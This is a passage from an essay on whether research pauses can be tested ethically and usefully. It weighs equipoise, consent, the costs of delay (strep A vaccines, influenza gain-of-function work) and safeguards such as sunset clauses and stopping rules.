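The postponement may not end on time. Suppose that a one-year pause has a 5 per cent chance of turning into a thirty-year ban. Its average length is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30, or about two and a half years, which is the relevant figure for estimating the benefits lost. Restrictions can loosen, as the recombinant DNA rules did, but those rules were loosened while contained experiments were producing reassuring results.

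Researchers may also leave the field. If a fifth of those remaining leave in each year of a complete stop, about half will be gone after three years, and new ones take years to train. A pause of a few weeks would drive few away, but after a long one, the field may restart with people who have to relearn what their predecessors knew.

Goodwill is harder to measure. Scientists who stop work over a danger that turns out to be imaginary may ignore the next request to pause. Thousands of recombinant DNA experiments caused no known health problem, so some biologists could have concluded that the 1974 moratorium was a false alarm. Influenza researchers still agreed to pause in 2012. One pause that looks needless in hindsight therefore doesn't have to use up a profession's goodwill, though several in quick succession might.

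The most serious problem is that careful people are the most likely to stop. Suppose that five equally able teams are pursuing a capability, that each has a 10 per cent chance of success in a year, and that two of them are careful. One of the careful teams will be first about 40 per cent of the time. If only those two pause for a year, there is a 27 per cent chance that a careless team succeeds during the pause, and the careful teams' chance of being first falls to 29 per cent. They can resume work, but they can't undo another team's discovery. If the capability is still distant, and each team's chance of success in a year is only 1 per cent, the same pause reduces the careful teams' chance only from 40 to 39 per cent. A pause by careful teams alone is therefore much easier to reverse when the capability is far away.

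### Equipoise

Even a reversible trial may wrong the people it affects. Under the principle of clinical equipoise, medical researchers may assign patients at random to two treatments only if experts reasonably disagree about which is better. In the mid-1990s, researchers testing a cheaper way to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies gave some women in poor countries a placebo. Critics objected that an existing course of the drug AZT was known to be better than a placebo.

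In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, MacKay (2018) develops a similar principle, policy equipoise, for randomised trials of public policy. Governments have duties of justice to their residents, such as providing education or health care. For each duty, they should adopt the best proven policy that respects people's rights and that they could afford in the long run if they raised and shared resources justly. A government may run or authorise a trial concerning such a duty only if, for every group in the trial, experts either know that the group's policy is better than the best proven one or reasonably disagree about whether it is.

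MacKay gives the example of a 2010 trial of a homelessness prevention programme in New York. The city offered help to 208 of the enrolled households and refused it to the other 207. Critics thought it unethical to refuse help that seemed to work. But the city was already helping 5,500 households a year and turning away about 1,500 eligible ones for lack of money, so the trial did not increase the number refused. The trial would still fail MacKay's test if the best proven policy was to help everyone and a just budget would have paid for it.

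Where funding is already scarce, it could be easier to test a way of slowing research. A funder that can support only half of the good proposals in a field could choose by lot which to fund this year and which to delay. No more researchers would have to wait than before. The funder would learn how many of the delayed projects found money elsewhere, but not whether the delays made the whole field reach its goal later.

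*Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous in their use of randomised trials* argues that policy cannot have an equivalent of clinical equipoise. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*, accepts that the clinical version is difficult to import into development economics but thinks MacKay's version avoids the difficulties. In practice, it can still be hard to tell whether reasonable and informed people disagree, as 3ie's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* points out.

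A trial postponement compares letting the research proceed with holding it back. When estimates of the danger differ more than a hundredfold, as they did between Clancy's two groups of forecasters, it is plausible that experts reasonably disagree about which is better. When researchers have already shown that a treatment works and only its distribution remains, experts know that proceeding is better for patients, so a government that postponed distribution merely to test whether it could be slowed would violate the principle.

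Early medical research is harder to judge. A government cannot owe its residents a treatment that nobody has invented, so postponing the research might seem to deprive them of nothing they have a right to. A patient could reply that funding medical research is itself a proven way to improve health, and that residents are entitled to that policy even though nobody can promise a particular cure. This reply seems right for medical research as a whole, but it is less convincing for one risky line of work, especially if the government spends the same money on other research into the same disease.

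MacKay allows an exception when people are not receiving the best policy anyway. A government agency that cannot provide the best policy may test a worse one if the trial is scientifically necessary, if experts don't know that any group will be worse off than under the current policy, if the best policy is unlikely to arrive soon, and if the government is likely to adopt the tested policy if it succeeds. The last condition would rule out a pause whose organisers don't intend to use the result.

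### Consent

If everyone whom a postponement might affect could refuse it, as patients can refuse to take part in a medical trial, a single refusal would be enough to prevent it. In *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*, MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that governments don't always need such consent. People have a veto over what others do to their bodies, but not over every law. They can vote against a sales tax, for example, but they still have to pay it. A legitimate government may therefore run an experiment without individual consent if the institution in charge has authority over that area of policy and if collecting the data does not violate anyone's autonomy. For actual regulations, MacKay and Chakrabarti add the safeguard that obtaining consent must be impracticable. Finland, for instance, made participation in its basic income experiment compulsory because volunteers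 might have differed from other people.

Whether a trial postponement is permissible depends partly on which institution imposes it. A legislature may have authority to restrict a whole line of research, while a health department may have authority only over how to apply existing law. A funding agency can probably suspend its own grants without new legislation, but that gives it no power over private laboratories. Inspecting a laboratory's computers to see whether work has stopped may need a separate legal basis or the owner's permission.

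MacKay and Chakrabarti also think a government may burden present residents to benefit future ones, as it does with a carbon tax. This helps justify a postponement meant to protect people not yet born. Their argument is less helpful when the people affected are foreigners. Delaying a treatment affects patients everywhere, including people who could not vote for the government that caused the delay. Those patients may have no right to another country's research, but a government that ignored them entirely would count only part of the harm.

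A company doesn't need authority over others to pause its own research, because it is only declining to do something. It may still have promised the work to patients, investors or staff.

### Patients who wait, and people at risk

Strep A vaccines are on Grace's list of slowed technologies. The United States long banned human trials of them because officials feared that a vaccine might cause rheumatic fever, an illness that can follow a strep infection and damage the heart. The ban shows how much waiting can matter, since by Grace's figures the bacterium killed some 500,000 people a year.

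Suppose, for illustration, that early vaccine research had a 20 per cent chance of success and that a successful vaccine would have prevented 30 per cent of the deaths. The expected loss from each year of delay is then

500,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 30,000 lives

The true loss could be zero, since there was still no licensed vaccine in 2025, about two decades after the ban ended, and the problem may be very hard. Or the ban may have dispersed the researchers who would have solved it. Nobody imposed the ban to find out whether it would slow research, but on these assumptions even a two-year trial would have had an expected loss of 60,000 lives, which is far too many to lose just to learn that.

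Supporters of postponement can reply that allowing research also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. This reply is weak in the strep A case, because the main risk fell on volunteers, and they or their parents could decide whether to accept it. It is much stronger for experiments that make influenza spread more easily, since an escaped virus could kill people who had never heard of the laboratory. A year's delay with an expected loss of 30,000 lives would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it averted a 0.3 per cent chance of an accident that would kill ten million people.

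In the influenza case, neither the patients who would wait nor the people who might be infected have consented, so a government cannot rely on consent to decide. It has to compare the harms and consider its own part in them. Paying for a dangerous experiment helps to create the risk, while forbidding privately funded work on a cure stops people from helping one another. So a pause in funding is usually easier to justify than a ban, though patients may lose just as much from the pause.

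Whatever the government decides, it owes something to the people its decision harms. It should tell them why they are waiting and when the postponement will end. It should also look for another way to help them, including by paying for measures that prevent similar deaths, since money cannot compensate someone who dies. During the strep A ban, for example, officials could have paid for wider treatment of strep throat with penicillin, which prevents many cases of rheumatic fever.

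### Safeguards and what they hide

A **sunset clause** makes a law expire on a stated date unless the legislature renews it. This counters inertia, because supporters of the restriction have to win another vote to keep it. The restriction may still last, however. The 1996 bar on federal money for embryo research is part of a yearly spending law, and Congress was still renewing it more than 25 years later. A trial with a sunset clause can also understate the leakage that a lasting restriction would cause, because researchers who know they can resume in a year may wait instead of moving abroad.

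**Experimental legislation** applies a rule to some places or groups for a limited time and requires an evaluation. In 1985 Tennessee's legislature authorised a randomised trial of class sizes, which included 328 classes in 79 schools. Such a law provides the authority and the comparison group that most pauses lack. But few research directions have that many comparable laboratories, and work can move to an unrestricted laboratory more easily than pupils can change schools. The law also treats similar people differently. MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, points out that random assignment distributes benefits as well as producing evidence.

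Exemptions protect the people who would lose most, such as patients close to receiving a treatment. But they also weaken the restriction being tested, which makes its effect harder to detect. The American gain-of-function pause, for example, exempted almost half of the projects it had halted. Applicants will learn to describe their work in whatever terms qualify for an exemption. The organisers can limit these problems by writing the criteria beforehand and publishing how much work they exempt.

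Compensation makes a pause fairer to researchers and easier to reverse, since a laboratory that can still pay its staff is less likely to lose them. But if laboratories are paid to stop, their compliance doesn't show whether they would stop without payment, or whether the government could afford to pay them for ten years. To get the money, some may also claim to have planned work they never intended to do.

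A **stopping rule** states in advance what would end the trial early. Doctors have to stop a trial once the evidence convinces experts that one treatment is better. The organisers of a postponement could likewise agree to stop if a blocked treatment proves effective, or if rivals take up more than half of the work. But each extra check of the data makes a false positive more likely. An analyst who checks five times, using the ordinary 5 per cent threshold each time, will report an effect about 14 per cent of the time when none exists. Stricter thresholds solve this but require more data. If the organisers stop early because rivals have taken up too much of the work, they won't find out whether the rivals' share would have fallen later.

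A trial in a low-stakes field may be safest, since a delay harms few people and failure is no disaster, but it is little guide to other fields because people have little reason to evade restrictions on something they hardly want. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons, which threatened the ozone layer, but did not restrict harder-to-replace uses such as refrigeration. Few other countries followed, and by 1988 Morone and Woodhouse could report that worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals were as high as at the height of the controversy. The aerosol ban showed that the government could restrict a product with ready substitutes, but gave little indication of whether it could restrict the other uses.

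Failure to slow research in a low-stakes field is more informative than success. If a government cannot stop a few researchers from doing something unprofitable, it will probably not stop many from doing something lucrative, unless the first attempt failed only because nobody tried to enforce it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage. A trial on a narrow, well-defined experiment will therefore probably make a method of slowing research look more effective than it would be against such capabilities.

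### What the main positions could accept

These positions have more in common on a trial postponement than on a permanent ban. A trial that met all of the following conditions would answer most of their objections:

| Condition | Whose objection it answers |
|---|---|
| Small, contained experiments continue | Wildavsky, and Morone and Woodhouse, who want people to keep learning about the technology |
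| The pause ends automatically, and research teams stay together | Collingridge, who wants decisions that people can reverse |
| The trial takes place while the capability is distant, or the leading rivals pause too | Bostrom, who thinks some failures allow no second attempt |
| It withholds no benefit that experts know people should already have | MacKay |
| An institution with authority over the work orders it, or the researchers agree to it | MacKay and Chakrabarti |
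| Somebody has committed to using the result | All of them, since otherwise people lose by waiting and nobody gains |

The first condition conflicts with the purpose of the trial. If contained experiments continue, the capability may advance almost as fast as before, and the organisers will learn little about whether a full stop would work. A reasonable compromise is to stop the most dangerous step and allow the rest, as the recombinant DNA rules did, although this tests a weaker restriction than people might need in an emergency.

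Even if everyone accepted a trial, people would still disagree about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Those who take the risk of a terminal disaster seriously will want researchers to show that their work is safe, while those who think such a disaster very unlikely will want the people calling for a halt to show that the work is dangerous. Morone and Woodhouse observe that who should bear the burden of proof is always a matter of judgement, and no trial of slowing research can settle it.

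Bostrom and Wildavsky would also disagree about whether a successful trial is good news. For Bostrom, a government that knows how to stop a line of research is better prepared to stop one that could cause a catastrophe. Wildavsky's reasoning implies that the government would also be more likely to stop research that would have made people safer, because it now knows that it can.
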